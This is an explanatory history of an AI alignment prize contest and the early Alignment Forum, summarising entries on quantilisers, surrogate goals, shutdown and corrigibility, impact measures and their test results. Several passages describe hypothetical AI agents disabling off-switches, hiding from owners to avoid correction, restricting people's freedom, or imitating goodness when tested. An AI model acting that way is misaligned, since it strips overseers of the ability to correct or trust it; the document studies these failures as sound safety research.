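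Suppose a person is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans. The plan with the highest score would cause a disaster that the score doesn't reflect. A maximiser always chooses that plan. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% chooses it once in 100 times, which makes it ten times as likely as the person to cause the disaster. No hidden fault in the scoring can raise that multiple. Choosing from the top half would lower it to two but give up much of the gain in reward. The limit gives little protection if people often choose disastrous plans themselves.

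If an agent applied the rule separately at each of ten steps, the multiple for the whole sequence could reach 10 to the power of 10. Kosoy's post instead applies the idea to the choice of a whole policy, and adds an unknown penalty to the reward to represent whatever the designers left out. She proved that the resulting policy can depend only on the current state, and that a computer can find it in a reasonable time. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extended this from approximate to exact solutions.

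Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the idea "might help mitigate the drawbacks of extreme optimization", and praised the rigorous treatment. Extreme optimisation causes extremal Goodhart, one of the problems in Garrabrant's taxonomy, so this entry proposed a partial remedy for it. Developers of language models now commonly use a related precaution. Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus that training should keep a model within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model. The two limits are closely related mathematically, since a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% has a KL divergence from its source of log 10, or about 2.3. This does not mean that the developers took the idea from Kosoy's post.

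In his first-round entry, Caspar Oesterheld asked which decision theory a learning process would produce. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Some philosophers say the agent should take both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But an agent that repeats whatever has paid well in the past will learn to take only the closed box, whichever choice its designers think is right. cousin_it reported that Oesterheld had studied such questions for reinforcement learning and for futarchy, a proposed form of government that uses betting markets to choose policies. The judges called his angle of attack new.

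### Changing what the machine wants

Tobias Baumann's *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* concerns an AI that people or other AIs might try to blackmail. Refusing every threat would remove the reason to make them, but only if everyone believed the AI would refuse, and one mistake could be terrible. Baumann suggested giving the AI an extra goal that doesn't matter to anyone, so that blackmailers would threaten that goal instead.

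Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply, and a criminal threatens to damage it unless the city pays 3 units of money. The damage would cost the city 10 and carrying out the threat would cost the criminal 1. The AI pays 70% of the time. When it refuses, the criminal does the damage. The average result for each side is:

- for the city, 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−10) = −5.1
- for the criminal, 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.8

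Now the city's engineers make the AI care about a worthless metal ball exactly as much as it cares about the water supply. The criminal threatens to melt the ball, and would also lose 1 by carrying out this threat. The AI still pays 70% of the time, so the criminal still gets 1.8 on average and has no reason to prefer the old threat. But when the AI refuses, the city loses only the ball, so its average result improves to 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1.

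This works only if the AI treats the ball exactly like the water supply and the criminal believes that it does. This is the main difficulty, because everyone knows why the engineers added the goal. If the AI starts refusing more often because nothing real is at stake, or if its owners overrule it, the criminal will go back to threatening the water. An AI that can modify itself might also remove the extra goal.

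The ball must also not be too easy to melt, or criminals who had never threatened the water supply might start making threats. If the number of threats doubled, the city's average loss in the example would rise to 4.2, most of the way back to the original 5.1.

The judges described this as adding failsafes to the AI's utility function and called it "a promising idea". They were happy to see it worked out in more detail, which suggests that they were rewarding the development of an existing idea as much as originality. Both the difficulty and the potential benefit are strategic, and the calculation above doesn't show whether a real blackmailer would go along.

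Carey's *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* returned to the question of shutdown. One family of designs has the machine plan as if nobody will ever press the off switch, so that it gains nothing by protecting itself from the switch. But such a machine accepts bad bets because it ignores the chance of being shut down. If its owner will press the switch with probability 0.5, the machine may pay 6 for something that brings in 10 only if the machine stays on, although the true expected return is 5. As with Baumann's AI, which has to care about something worthless, the adjustment that removes one bad incentive distorts other decisions.

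### Maps of the problem

Several winning entries aimed to describe the problems that needed solving. The longest of these was *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, which took first prize in the second round. A history-based agent considers everything it has seen and done, and doesn't assume that its latest observation reveals the whole state of the world. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the paper for its detailed and rigorous account of possible sources of misalignment, which tied together much earlier work. Such a synthesis makes a field easier to enter even when few of its parts are new.

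One reader's detailed notes under the results included an objection to the paper's measure of misalignment, which compares how much utility the human and the AI get from the same policy. If the AI ranked every policy exactly as the human does but assigned utilities twice as large, the measure would register a misalignment, although both would choose the same policy. Conversely, the two might assign the same utility to one policy while the AI preferred a different one. The reader thought comparing the policies each would choose would be better.

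The reader also objected to a remedy called decoupled data. An agent that learns about reward only from its own sensors may tamper with them. With decoupled data, people can also tell it about situations it isn't in, which makes tampering easier to detect. The reader agreed that this was useful but doubted that it solved the deeper problem of induction. However many situations people describe, the agent will eventually meet one they didn't, and it may generalise in a way nobody wanted.

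The reader also saw a problem with judging an agent's behaviour against what would happen if it did nothing. If a working AI suddenly produced no output, its programmers would be confused and try to repair it, so the agent would treat a room full of confused programmers as the normal state of the world. Everitt, who might otherwise have waited months for such criticism, thanked the reader and said he would update the draft within a few weeks.

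Kosoy's third award was for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which set out the reasons for her mathematical work. The agenda connects theorems about regret to a larger plan for making AI safe, in which researchers use the mathematics of learning to state what an aligned agent should achieve and then prove that some algorithm achieves it. The traps of delegative reinforcement learning fit into this plan because an agent that learns only from its own mistakes cannot learn about fatal ones.

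Mowshowitz and Slepnev found the agenda much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. They most valued that Kosoy had explained her choice of problems "in concrete enough ways to encourage productive debate and disagreement". They gave her a larger award for the agenda than for her earlier proofs, which only a few readers could follow. When the contest ended, she offered to spend about four hours a week mentoring new researchers, especially any who wanted to work on the agenda.

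Garrabrant's second-round posts were much shorter. *Robustness to Scale*, the most popular, asks whether a safety proposal would still work if an AI turned out to be more or less capable than its designers assumed. Garrabrant observed that readers ranked his four posts in the opposite order to his own. One reader, ESRogs, voted for three of them but not for *Don't Condition on No Catastrophes*, because he doubted its advice about how to discuss the arrival of advanced AI. He wrote that the others only laid out concepts, which were easier to endorse. His remark may also help explain why taxonomies and maps did well, since a reader can find a distinction useful without accepting any particular plan.

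Abram Demski and Garrabrant shared a first prize in the last round for *Embedded Agency*, which surveys the questions behind MIRI's research. The usual theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, can in principle hold a complete model of it in mind, and cannot be altered by it. A real AI is part of the world it is trying to understand. It is much smaller than that world, is made of parts that could be altered, and may have to predict itself.

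A simple choice between $5 and $10 shows how self-prediction can go wrong. An agent outside the problem works out what follows from each action and takes the $10. An embedded agent may know its own program well enough to prove what it will do. Suppose it proves that it will take the $5. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the statement "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" is true. The agent then takes the $5 because the alternative looks worse, which makes its proof correct. To avoid this, the agent would need to consider what would happen if it acted differently, but how to define that exactly for an agent that knows its own program is unsolved.

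The survey also covers how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to model, pass on its goals to a more capable successor, and prevent its own parts from pursuing goals of their own. The discussion of successors draws on Garrabrant's earlier winning entry. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the version published as a paper, uses Goodhart's law to explain why small errors in a goal become serious when a powerful agent pursues it. The regressional type looks the easiest to handle, because an agent that knows how noisy its measure is can correct for the noise, as in the funding example. The extremal type is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

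Two other winners focused on the people whose goals an AI is supposed to serve. Stuart Armstrong won for *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and related posts, and the judges praised his productivity in finding ways in which human values are under-defined. A paper he also submitted in that round argues that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. A person who chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and choose as badly as possible, and the paper proves that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help to distinguish the two. An AI therefore needs some assumption about how people fall short of their own goals. Gao and colleagues later cited this work when they acknowledged that their own experiment, which treated one model's scores as the truth, could not show how far human judgements differ from what people want.

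Wei Dai's *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* added that human values may not stay fixed while an AI learns them. An AI that does what its users ask might still put them in situations so unfamiliar that their judgement fails. Other AIs might also deliberately manipulate the users, and the first AI would then act on their corrupted wishes.

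## What newcomers submitted: entries that won and entries that lost

The other five awards went to four people with little or no standing in the field: John Maxwell, Alex Mennen, Alex Zhu and Alexander Turner, who won twice. Maxwell sketched a design for a complete safe AI, Mennen worked on a puzzle in mathematical logic, and Turner started with the example of a robot that breaks vases. Losing entrants chose equally varied subjects, and some worked on the same problems as the winners.

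### A design the judges disliked and a puzzle about trust

John Maxwell won $2,000 in the first round for *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*. "Friendly AI" is an older name for an aligned AI. An ontology is the set of categories a system uses to divide the world, such as person, vase or promise, and "autogeneration" means the system produces these categories itself. cousin_it wrote in the results that the judges "aren't fans of John's overall proposal" but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing.

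The reasons for this split verdict probably appear in the comments under *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, where someone who was apparently Maxwell defended top-down design. A software architect starts with a vague idea of the whole, divides it into parts and then refines each part. At first every part lacks a full specification, so pointing this out about one part is not a useful objection. Better objections would be that the finished system would not do what people need, that nobody could make a certain part secure, or that one part is as hard to build as the whole. The commenter considered it progress to turn an impossible problem into several extremely difficult ones.

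He illustrated this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. OpenAI was looking for a remedy. He thought other people could usefully ask whether a safe AI could be built with that remedy, since the answer would show how much OpenAI's work mattered. He also thought contests suited this kind of design work because academic journals already published research like OpenAI's.

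One of the organisers replied that software development was a poor model for alignment, which he thought was closer to fundamental science. He wrote that the commenter's post had made several real advances at the start, then spent many pages on a software design from which he learned nothing. If the post was Maxwell's, the judges gave the prize for its opening and overlooked the rest. This was generous to a newcomer, but other entrants could have wrongly concluded from the award that the organisers wanted complete designs.

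Mennen also received $2,000, for two posts. The first was about how one agent can make its reasoning legible to another, meaning that the other can rely on its conclusions. Agents in this literature reason within formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove its own consistency, so an agent can prove the soundness of systems weaker than its own, but not of its own or a stronger one.

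Suppose Ada reasons in a stronger system than Bob. She tells him she has proved something, but he cannot accept it because he cannot prove that her system is sound. Mennen suggested that Ada use a third system, weak enough for Bob to prove sound, for anything Bob has to rely on. Bob also needs to know that she is doing this. If Ada makes the decision quickly enough, Bob can check by simulating her up to that point.

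Mennen applied the idea to an agent that designs its own successors and leaves them notes. Each agent has to be able to vouch for its successor, so the successor must use a weaker system. If the systems are numbered by strength, an agent at level 10 trusts levels 0 to 9. If that agent proves a useful fact using only system 3 and writes a 3 on the note, its successors at levels 9 to 4 can accept the note without repeating the proof, but the successor at level 3 can't. A chain of successors that starts at level 10 also ends after ten steps. Mennen numbered the systems with infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, so the chain is astronomically long but still ends.

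Mennen's other application was a version of Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking one box or two, in which the player has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor first commits to a weak system that the player knows is sound, then runs the player's program to see what the player will do. The player simulates the predictor up to this commitment, concludes that the prediction will be correct, and takes only the closed box. The solution assumes that the predictor wants the player to do this. A reader who had been hoping for such a solution asked how an agent would know when to restrict itself, unless someone told it that a weaker reasoner existed.

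Mennen's second post, on learning the goals of simple agents, was closer to engineering, and the judges called it "a potentially good step for real world AI alignment". He first considered how to recover a concept that an agent was trained to recognise, and then how to recover the rules of a game from an agent that plays it. Such cases are useful because people can check the answer. The rules of checkers are known, so people can tell whether a program has inferred them correctly from a trained player, but nobody has a complete list of human values to compare with a machine's guess.

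Zhu won the smallest award of the contest, $1,000 in the second round, for several posts. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised them for framing problems well and starting "a surprising amount of good discussion". Framing a problem well can help others solve it, as with Garrabrant's posts in the same round. But the judges also credited Zhu for other people's replies, as they did Turner in the next round. That favoured newcomers who posted where specialists would read and answer them.

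### Turner's list of permitted changes

Turner's awards are the best documented of the five, because he explained how he did the work and later published it as research papers. He studied side effects. Victoria Krakovna, who works on the same subject, said on AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that an agent does not need in order to achieve its objective. In the standard example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching the other side, it has no reason to go round the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else that the robot should leave alone.

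An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world, which the designer adds to an agent's ordinary goal. The obvious version measures how much the agent has changed the world from how it would otherwise have been. It penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one. Krakovna had pointed out that an agent with a small penalty of this kind might rescue a vase, collect a reward for the rescue and then smash the vase to cancel the penalty. An AI that cured cancer might likewise kill as many people as it had saved.

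Turner, posting as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* in June 2018, proposed listing the changes an agent may make and penalising all others. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object is. Suppose it is 95% sure that an object is a vase and 5% sure that it is a heap of shards, and a collision reverses these figures. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the agent receives a penalty proportional to 0.9. It learns the list of permitted changes, called the whitelist, by watching examples of acceptable behaviour. If the examples include washing up, the agent is not penalised for turning a dirty plate into a clean one. Each permission applies in one direction only, so permission to mend vases does not allow the agent to break them.

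He thought mistakes in the list would usually be harmless, because an agent with too short a list would miss opportunities but would not do damage. To test the method, he ran an ordinary learning agent and one with a whitelist on 100 randomly generated grids. He rewarded both for reaching a goal quickly and did not explicitly penalise either for breaking things. He also simulated errors in recognising objects. At reasonable error rates, the agent with the whitelist finished every grid without side effects, while the other broke more than 80 vases. But the grids came already divided into objects, so the test showed only that the method worked when its main assumption held.

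Turner discussed the method's faults at length. An agent with a whitelist could wipe a hard drive with a magnet, because the drive would still be a drive. It could make a forbidden change so slowly that the method would treat it as noise. If it came to see a tiled floor as a collection of separate tiles, it might no longer count removing one as damage. The fault he found hardest, which he called clinginess, was that the penalty applied to changes no matter who made them, so the agent had a reason to stop other people from making changes too. The easiest way to avoid the penalty might be to put everything in protective storage.

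### A critic sets the next problem

Abram Demski, who later shared the final round's other first prize, wrote a long reply calling clinginess the most damning of these faults. He argued that a safeguard should not make an AI worse if the AI already has the right goals. A whitelist could, because even a well-meaning AI might try to take control of the universe to prevent changes not on the list. He also argued that if the penalty covered only immediate effects, the agent would not care about vases that fell after it had left the room. But if the penalty also covered later effects, the agent might cure a patient and then kill him, because a living patient would go on to cause all sorts of changes.

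Demski also questioned whether such work belonged in the field. He feared that methods for protecting vases from household robots would give people false confidence about far more capable machines, and that researchers would drift towards scoring well on test cases. Turner answered that he had led readers from a plausible method to its deeper failure, and that this might draw people working on near-term safety towards the harder problem. Demski explained that he had objected mainly to Turner's confidence that the method would help in the short and medium term. He would have accepted a post that presented it as an interesting idea that didn't work. He apologised for antagonising a newcomer. Turner admitted that he had flinched but thanked him for the detailed criticism.

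Another reader doubted that side effects would matter much in the long run, because some tasks, such as making money or winning a war, can't be done without large effects. Only an AI with a detailed model of its user's values could tell the acceptable effects from the others, the reader argued, and such an AI would not need a separate penalty. Turner replied that the penalty was meant as a second line of defence, like an off-switch, for people who could not be sure that the AI had the right values. This answers the objection only for tasks an AI can do with a small impact.

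Turner took his next subject from his argument with Demski. In a comment on cousin_it's announcement of the final results, he recalled thinking that a solution to clinginess would justify a whole summer's work. He found one on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland. The work took about five hours of thought, three of formalising and five of making the post presentable. Whitelisting had taken him much longer. He had the main idea within an hour of first thinking about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but then worked on it in his spare time for a few months, perhaps five to ten hours a week, and thought about it on his two daily walks, in the shower and in dull classes. He turned an extended version into his final project for a statistics course.

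Turner posted his answer, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, on 30 June 2018, the last day of the third round. He wanted to separate what an agent causes from what people do. Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent never acted doesn't work, because people respond to the agent and their responses then count as its effects. In Turner's example, a machine pushes a vase to one side and a man then decides to break it. If the machine had done nothing, the vase would have been out of his reach.

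Turner solved this by comparing acting with not acting at each step separately. When the machine pushes the vase, the only difference is that the vase moves. At the next step, the vase has already moved, and the man breaks it whether or not the machine does anything more. The machine is therefore not penalized for the breakage and has no reason to restrain him. A further condition covers harm that the machine itself prevents. If it knocks a vase off a table and catches it, it is not penalized, because the vase never breaks.

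Turner himself described a drawback of this solution. If an agent is not responsible for what people do, it can avoid the penalty by making them act for it, for example by threatening them, but if it is responsible for everything people do in response to it, it has a reason to take away their freedom. Turner saw no way to distinguish forcing someone to break a vase from merely acting before that person chose to break it, unless the designer first decided which kinds of influence were acceptable. He was more pessimistic at the end of the work than at the start.

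A commenter found another problem with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it several steps later, the comparison may already include the damage by the time it happens. Forbidding the agent to put vases on belts would be wrong in a vase factory, where the belt carries them to the next stage. Turner agreed that the objection was correct for the post as written, and clarified how he meant later effects to count. He added that an ideal solution would probably have far fewer adjustable parts.

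Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the two posts a $2,500 award and said they were especially happy with the discussion that the posts had generated.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

Turner had dropped the whitelist by the autumn. The list of his posts on the subject, *impact regularization*, includes one from early September on what an impact measure should achieve and one from two weeks later proposing a new measure. On 28 December, three days before the final deadline, he posted *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It won $7,500, and CHAI (2019) reported that its former intern had won.

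The new method measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so it does not need to know what objects are. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) described a factory robot that might spill paint or break an expensive machine. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any kind of product. The designers' intended goal is probably among those that suffer, even if they failed to write it down. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals is therefore likely to remain able to pursue the right one once someone corrects its instructions.

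The designer gives the agent its main reward and a set of auxiliary goals. The value of an action for an auxiliary goal is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal in future if it took the action now, with distant rewards counting for less. In its simplest form, the method is:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × sum over the auxiliary goals of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

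The vertical bars mean that a rise counts as much as a fall. The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are two auxiliary goals. Smashing through a vase earns a reward of 1 and changes the two values by 3 and 0. A detour takes longer, so it earns 0.9, and it changes the values by 0.5 and 0.

- for smashing the vase, 1 − 0.5 × (3 + 0) = −0.5
- for the detour, 0.9 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.65

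The agent takes the detour, although nobody has told it about vases.

The 2019 paper also divides the sum by the total value of the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing, because the goals' units are arbitrary. If that total is 10, smashing the vase is worth 1 − 0.5 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.85 and the detour is worth 0.875, so the agent takes the detour. If the total is 20, the agent smashes the vase unless the designer raises λ. Turner and his co-authors suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of releasing an agent that is too bold.

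Nobody minds if an agent gets better at serving them, but gains in ability are penalised along with losses to give the agent a reason not to avoid correction. If the agent would be switched off unless it acted, hiding from its owners would preserve its ability to pursue every goal, and a method that penalised only losses would not penalise hiding.

### Five small grids and an off-switch

To test the method, Turner and colleagues used five small grids, each designed to tempt an agent into one kind of mistake:

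- pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet that is already on its way to someone

The agent could move in four directions or stand still, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, so doing both scored −1. The agent did not observe this penalty. By default it had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the grid. It trained for 6,000 episodes, and the published averages cover 50 trials.

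The random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue others, a designer would have had to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that happened to discourage side effects. Turner and his co-authors took the result as evidence that these abilities are related. They also reported that versions of their method compared favourably with relative reachability, Krakovna's method of penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

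The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test, for the same reason as the vase on the conveyor belt. The switch would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. If the agent stood still at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so waiting hardly changed its prospects. In the experiments, each step counted for 99.6% of the one before. Under an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, staying on for good is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250, but comparing one step at a time penalizes the agent by only 1 for disabling the switch. To see the full difference, the agent needs to simulate several steps ahead using a good model of its surroundings, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to keep machines open to correction.

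The measure also counts changes in the agent's own abilities, not in those of the people around it. It doesn't penalize an action that hurts someone if the action leaves the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal unchanged.

### A harder test

Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much more complicated test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They thought impact measures, including Turner's, needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game with billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the first grids. Patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it.

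Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took up the challenge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, giving the agent a single auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty in place. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, without a penalty.

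The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The main reward did not depend on the green cells.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
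| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The method did well in the last task, which is encouraging because that task was the most chaotic. In the static tasks, a much cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state often prevented more damage, though the agent earned less reward. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward.

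The benefit varied between sets of runs. In a separate set on the easy task, the same default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. Extra auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the small grids, but the results with four and eight of them in SafeLife surprised the researchers. In the main comparison, they tested each agent on the levels where it had trained, so those figures don't show how it would behave on new levels. And because the method affects only the behaviour an agent ends up with, the agent can still do damage while learning.

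Turner told AXRP in 2021 that he had wanted the first paper to show how an agent could end up able to serve the true human goal without knowing anything about it. He added that the work had laid the foundation for how he thought about side effects. He included it in his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, whose title reflects the shift in his interest from side effects to power. The two are connected because penalizing an agent for gaining ability also penalizes it for gaining power.

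He later rejected an assumption behind his 2018 posts, that a reward function determines what a trained agent wants. He came to think that rewards mostly determine how strongly each experience reshapes the agent during training. On this view, subtracting a penalty from the reward may still produce a cautious agent, as it did in SafeLife, but nobody can infer from the formula alone that the agent will want to be cautious.

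Other researchers still build on the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, instead of having the designer fix it in advance, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. It also replaces the values of auxiliary goals with any score the designer chooses, so the method can be used where nobody can calculate those values.

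### Entries that lost

The judges did not publish their reasons for rejecting entries, so any account of why some lost is an interpretation. This comparison covers seven entries from the first two rounds, mostly as their authors described them in the threads. These descriptions are shorter than the entries and may make some look vaguer than they were.

*Raising Moral AI* appeared in full as a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement. It argued that no set of rules can cover every case and that a powerful machine would find the exceptions. It reasoned that a robot that feels pain will learn to avoid lava and cliffs without a list of dangers, and that a machine that has experienced loss might likewise learn not to hurt others. It proposed filling a simulated world with agents about as intelligent as people, observing them for a long time, and bringing the best of them, "someone on the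 level of Gandhi", into the real world. The agents would preferably not know what they were, so that they could not start improving themselves.

The choice of agents, which the author called the most critical step, is also the weakest. An agent may behave well because it is good, because it lacks the power to do harm, or because it suspects that someone is testing it. The proposal offers no way to tell these apart, so an agent that only imitates goodness could pass the test. Slepnev found the same flaw in many entries. Readers voted the proposal down, although one later defended it as probably the only way to get machines with the right values.

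Roland Pihlakas proposed that AI should aim for homeostasis, as a body does when it keeps its temperature within a narrow range, instead of maximising utility. A machine designed to keep between 90 and 110 paperclips in stock would have no reason to make a million. He said the change would make AI significantly safer but not completely safe, a more modest claim than those in many entries. His proposal addressed the same danger as Kosoy's award-winning work on quantilisation, the harm that comes from pushing a goal to extremes, but Kosoy had proved how much her method limits that danger. Pihlakas's summary in the thread also did not address the possibility that a machine with a target range might still take drastic steps to prevent anyone from ever moving its stock outside that range.

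The other five entries were:

- a blog post that used parenthood to explain why alignment is hard, because its author thought stories about paperclips did not persuade the public
- *Friendly AI via Agency Sustainment* by Berick Cook, who had been considering the idea for several months before the contest prompted him to write it up
- the draft that built on *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper about shutdown
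- an article by Pihlakas on self-deception in AI, which he traced to limits on what a system can attend to
- a post on "super-boxing", a variation on the idea of confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through narrow channels

The most obvious difference is scope, since most of the winners worked on a small part of the problem. Mennen dealt with one obstacle to trust between agents, and Turner offered a precaution to add to whatever else people did. Among the losing entries, *Raising Moral AI* aimed at the whole problem, as did Cook's, judging by its title. But Maxwell's winning entry was as ambitious as either, and the shutdown draft lost despite its narrow scope.

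Precision matters more when two people have had the same idea. In a comment under the second round's results, Pihlakas linked to texts he had first published ten years earlier. They proposed letting a robot make only permitted changes and ranking its duty to keep future options open above all its tasks. These ideas resemble the two for which Turner won $10,000. Turner expressed them as quantities a program could calculate, and then ran the program. This made it possible to discover that the method failed with an off-switch, which nobody could have learned from the general principle.

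Turner also knew what others had tried. Before proposing his own impact measure, he explained why earlier ones failed, and when he found that Yudkowsky had already published one of his insights, he told his readers. The shutdown draft also started from a published paper, and its author asked whether anyone had thought of the approach before. Pihlakas compared his article on self-deception with other known problems. By contrast, *Raising Moral AI* cited nobody. The parenting post's author was, in their own words, "still reading and learning in the area", and wrote for the public, so specialists were unlikely to learn anything new from the post.

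The winners also made it easier for readers to prove them wrong. Turner listed his method's failures in order of difficulty, so Demski could begin with the worst, and readers could check each step of Mennen's argument. *Raising Moral AI* is harder to test, and it adds that our own world might be such a simulation, with the best people going on to the real one after death.

None of these qualities guaranteed an award. The shutdown draft had most of them. In the second round, Stuart Armstrong submitted a paper on a machine that only answers questions, a form of boxing. He treated the danger of manipulation as a cryptography problem and gave two designs to solve it. The judges gave him an award for other work and did not mention this paper. With so many entries for so few awards, the judges must have turned down some good work.

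Timing may also have helped Turner. He posted his first entry two weeks before the deadline, received Demski's criticism, and submitted his answer to it in the same round. Cook submitted just before a deadline, which left no time to receive criticism and answer it in that round.

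## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a way in, 2017–2019

Turner could answer Demski's criticism within a single round because both wrote on LessWrong, where anyone could open an account and post. The Alignment Forum opened in beta ten days after that round closed. It gave specialists a quieter place to talk and restricted who could post there directly. Newcomers still started on LessWrong, but someone established in the field now decided whether their work also appeared on the Alignment Forum.

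### From an email group to two linked sites

MIRI had run a specialists' site before. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced a public forum for technical discussion of MIRI's research problems. Many of the early users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or had written on LessWrong, according to *Welcome new contributors*, the post that opened the site to more people. MIRI wanted a place where mathematicians could work together in public and new people could find and join them. But the moderators ruled out general machine learning, philosophy of mind and existential risk unless a post applied them directly to MIRI's questions. People could ask questions about the new site on LessWrong, under *New forum for MIRI research*.

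LessWrong moved to new software in 2017 and 2018, and the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the same software for the EA Forum. Ryan Carey, who won an award in the prize's last round, had set up the original EA Forum, so he was well known in the effective altruism community, regardless of his standing in alignment research.

The LessWrong team and the people behind MIRI's forum for alignment specialists spent several months discussing whether to rebuild that forum on LessWrong's software. Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, announced the result on 10 July 2018 in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He wrote that the old site was hard to maintain and hard to bring new researchers into. It also served only one approach to alignment, and he thought people with different approaches needed to talk to each other. Arnold valued LessWrong's openness because it had let newcomers catch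 up and take part, but he thought researchers also needed a "semi-private forum".

Some readers disliked the arrangement at once. One hated seeing the site single out a class of approved people, and asked the developers to at least hide the distinction from everyone else. A user who wrote a lot of mathematics complained about the new editor. At first, it did not let this user paste in an essay written in a separate editor, as the old site had, and changing one copy of a formula silently changed the other copy. Users could already switch to a plain-text editor in their settings, and the developers soon added support for mathematics to that editor.

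The Forum launched on 29 October 2018, replacing MIRI's forum and taking over its posts. Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of its main goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. The developers also arranged for researchers to publish three series of introductory posts, starting with *Embedded Agency*, for which Demski and Garrabrant later shared a first prize.

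That choice did not suit every beginner. A reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 took the Forum's reading list literally and began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*. In a comment on the list, the reader recalled that it was confusing as an introduction but seemed better later on. This is one person's experience, but a survey of unsolved problems is an odd place to start for someone who doesn't yet know why they are considered problems.

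### From a first post to membership

At launch, everything on the Forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment on it. A newcomer could join the discussion within minutes and reply to a MIRI researcher on the day the researcher posted, though the researcher might not read the reply. During the beta, one commenter predicted that most Forum authors would look at LessWrong comments, perhaps with less interest than they took in each other's. The developers were still working out how to handle those comments at that point, and early users asked them to make the comments easier to find.

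Readers' votes gave each post, comment and user a score called karma, and the two sites kept separate scores. A Forum member could promote a LessWrong post or comment to the Forum if they thought it was good enough, though during the beta only administrators could do this. If a member promoted the student's post, and it had 30 points from general readers' votes and 5 from Forum members' votes, LessWrong would show a score of 35 with a smaller 5 beside it, and the Forum would show only the 5.

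After a single promotion, the student could collect Forum karma, use it to vote on other people's work there, and reply to members who commented on her post. If members promoted her work often and gave it enough karma, the software would recommend her for membership to the moderators, who would decide. The 30 points from general readers did not count towards this recommendation, so a popular writer whom members ignored could remain a non-member indefinitely.

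The last step was much harder than the others. According to the FAQ published at launch, the forum had about 50 to 100 members and would add new ones rarely and slowly. The team planned to let one moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI invite members. Few people got in through the application form. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a newly approved member asked why they had been approved. A moderator replied that, shortly before a summer event, he had gone through a pile of old applications and approved three or four people. He expected people to join by writing comments that members promoted, by doing alignment work that he already knew and liked, or by attending the right event. Only the first of these was open to someone unknown in the field.

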